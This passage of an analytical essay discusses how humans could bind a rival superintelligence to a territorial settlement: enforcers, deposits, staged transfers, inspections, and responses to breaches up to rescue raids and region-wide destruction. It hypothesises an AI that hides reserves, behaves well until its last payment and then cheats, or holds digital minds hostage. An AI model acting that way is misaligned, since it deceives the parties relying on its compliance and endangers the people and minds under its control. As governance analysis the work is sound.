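To limit the surveillance, Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and, ideally, the expansion of space had permanently separated the galaxies, so that a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. Most lives might come after the switch-off, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under a nightwatchman. Forethought admits that switching off would leave suffering risks uncovered. In ceded territory, the nightwatchman should therefore stay on, because if most lives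 come later, so do most of the potential victims.

### Would a rival let an enforcer in?

Forethought's plan assumes that whoever launches the probes can put a nightwatchman on each of them. A rival superintelligence would have to agree to this, and it would have reason to refuse, because a nightwatchman with a decisive advantage in a territory would control that territory. By accepting, the rival would give back much of what it had just won. A neighbour strong enough to impose nightwatchmen might not have needed to cede the territory.

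Stone notices a similar problem with alien civilisations, which an enforcer could govern only by dominating them or getting them to agree. Agreement would be hard to get even from other humans. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, expects the major spacefaring states to oppose any new body with authority over them. Several countries, including the United States, have stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it created an international authority to govern seabed mining.

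The dilemma is hardest to escape if the enforcer belongs to the human side. If both sides accepted the same narrow enforcer, each would give up the power to break a few rules and gain protection from the other. In the earlier example, a ban on suffering workers would reduce the output of the rival's 40 systems by the equivalent of 0.4 of a system. Suppose a reliable enforcer also kept the peace so well that the rival could cut its defence spending by the equivalent of two systems. It would then gain 1.6 systems overall. But if it thought there was a chance q that the human side had secretly corrupted the enforcer and would use it to seize all 40, it would accept only if

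40 × q < 1.6

or, in other words, if q were below 4%. The human side would have to ask the same question about the rival, with 60 systems to lose. Each would need to be very confident in a machine stronger than itself, so this reply is only as good as the methods for checking such a machine.

Installing the enforcer before anyone expands into space would make it easier to accept, because the rival would not be giving up power it already had. There would also be time to design it. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that delay loses only about one part in five billion of reachable resources a year, so a thousand years of design would lose about one five-millionth of them. Both sides would have to delay expansion in the meantime, and either might secretly launch a probe. Stone thinks that later, faster ships could probably catch up with an early mission, though its crew might resist being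 governed. None of this would help beings already living under the rival, whose territory would need an enforcer from the first day.

More radically, the two sides could build a joint successor and hand everything over to it. Tomasik suggests something close to this for human factions, who could agree on a single "compromise payload" and spread it evenly through space. No faction could then cheat by colonising more than its share. In a settlement with the rival, the successor might give 60% of the weight to human values and 40% to the rival's goals, subject to the protective terms. The rival would no longer rule any territory, so nobody would have to live under it.

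*AI 2027 Response* doubts that two AIs could extract and combine their values in time. Tomasik worries about whether any mind that keeps learning can hold on to its original goals for billions of years. Transferring forces to the successor would also be dangerous. The two sides could do it a little at a time, so that neither was ever far behind, but a side that had hidden a large enough reserve could turn on the other at the end.

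A shared enforcer looks possible in principle for star systems that are still empty, and the rival might even want one. The dilemma seems to remain for territory that the rival already holds and has fortified, and the human side would have to rely on weaker tools there.

### Deposits, instalments and payments

The simplest of these is a deposit that the rival forfeits if it breaks the terms. Let g be everything the rival would gain by cheating, d the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, and f the chance that they wrongly accuse a rival that has complied. The deposit D deters cheating if

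D > g / (d − f)

In the example, cheating is worth 0.4 of a star system. If inspectors catch 10% of cheats and wrongly accuse 1% of honest parties, the deposit has to be worth at least 4.4 systems. If they accused honest parties as often as cheats, no deposit would be large enough. Nobody has yet shown that a test for digital suffering would accuse cheats more often than honest parties.

The human side would be a poor choice to hold the deposit, since it could invent a breach and keep it. The parties could instead set aside a few star systems that neither may use until both agree to release them. Neither would then profit from a false accusation, but a long dispute would still keep the rival from using the systems.

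If territory is handed over in stages, the systems still owed act as a deposit, which shrinks with each instalment. Suppose the rival receives 40 systems in ten instalments of four. After nine instalments, it could gain 0.36 of a system by cheating throughout its territory, but would lose the last four systems if caught. Ignoring false alarms, a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a patient rival could behave well until it received the tenth instalment and then cheat, much as the Nazis waited for the Upper Silesian convention to expire.

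Payments for continued compliance can go on indefinitely. But a rival that is paid every year can threaten every year to break the terms unless it gets more, which is why a single payment was preferred in the original settlement. Fixing the amount permanently would help, as long as the human side could be relied on to refuse any increase.

If the human side compensated the rival with energy or computer chips, it would strengthen a rival it might one day have to fight. It could instead do something the rival values inside human territory, as Earl does for Andy. A rival that wanted paperclips might accept paperclips made and kept on the human side of the border, where it could not turn them into weapons. The human side could stop making them as soon as it heard of a breach. Its response would not have to travel back to the rival's territory, so the relevant delay would be half as long. The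 rival would then need its own inspectors to count the paperclips.

Each side could also let the other examine the machinery that carries out its promises, such as a system that stops payment automatically when a monitor reports a breach. This would reveal much less than inspecting a whole mind, but the uninspected mind might find a way around the machinery. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to open their installations in space to one another's representatives on a reciprocal basis. Haqq-Misra notes that no case has yet tested how such inspections would work.

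### What should follow a breach?

Some breaches would be honest mistakes. If minds of a design that both sides had approved turned out to suffer, the rival might be willing to stop running them and help find a replacement. Its neighbour should normally start by demanding that the rival pause the activity and let inspectors in by a deadline, which would have to be very short for fast digital minds. If the rival refused, the neighbour could stop payments, freeze the deposit, suspend further transfers of territory and offer refuge to anyone who escaped.

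Even these measures can backfire. The payment may be the rival's only reason to avoid using workers that suffer, so a neighbour that permanently stops paying also gives up its influence. It should make clear what would restart the payments. Tomasik points to tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which strategies repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The successful ones never cheated first, retaliated when the other side cheated, and resumed cooperating when the other side did. But two strict retaliators can keep punishing each other long after a single mistaken accusation, so the neighbour might do better to overlook one doubtful breach than to retaliate for every one.

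Responses more forceful than sanctions include, in order of escalation, sabotage, seizing a particular site, reconquering a star system, and general war. All of them would have to meet the usual criteria for intervention, and defence dominance would make the larger operations unlikely to succeed. A raid on a single data centre might be feasible if the settlement had left the neighbour an enclave nearby. The raiders would need to capture the hardware intact, because bombing it would kill the minds inside. They would also need to act before the rival could delete those minds or send copies elsewhere.

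A failed attack could leave more victims than before. Suppose 10 billion digital minds are suffering, and the rival would respond to a failed rescue by creating another 10 billion. An attempt with a 30% chance of freeing everyone leaves an expected 14 billion victims, compared with 10 billion if nobody tries. More generally, if failure would multiply the number of victims by m, a rescue reduces the expected number only if its chance of success is greater than

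1 − 1/m

That is 50% if the number would double (m = 2) and 90% if it would grow tenfold (m = 10). The rival chooses m, so it has a reason to threaten a large one. It could hold every mind in its territory hostage even if it did not want to hurt them. A limit on its total computing power would weaken the threat.

Force makes more sense when the rival is already killing everyone it can reach. It is also more likely to succeed before the rival has built its defences. But the case for acting early supports preventive war as well as rescue, and the human side could use a doubtful breach as a pretext. Korhonen recalls that in 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff raised with President Eisenhower the idea of deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten America. The reasoning was that if war was bound to come eventually, it would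 be less destructive sooner. The United States did not follow the advice, and the war did not happen.

If nobody could free the victims, some people might want to destroy the whole region to end their suffering. Stone thinks this is the most likely reason anyone would set off a galaxy-wide catastrophe, and raises the possibility of deliberately leaving a way to do it in case every other safeguard failed. Destroying the region would kill people who wanted to live, along with minds that inspectors had only guessed were in pain, and a weapon like vacuum decay would spread past the border. A strike on the power supply might do less harm. Digital minds would stop running, and so stop suffering, and their files could survive in storage for someone to revive later. But the rival might have backup generators, and any humans who depended on the same power for air or heat would die.
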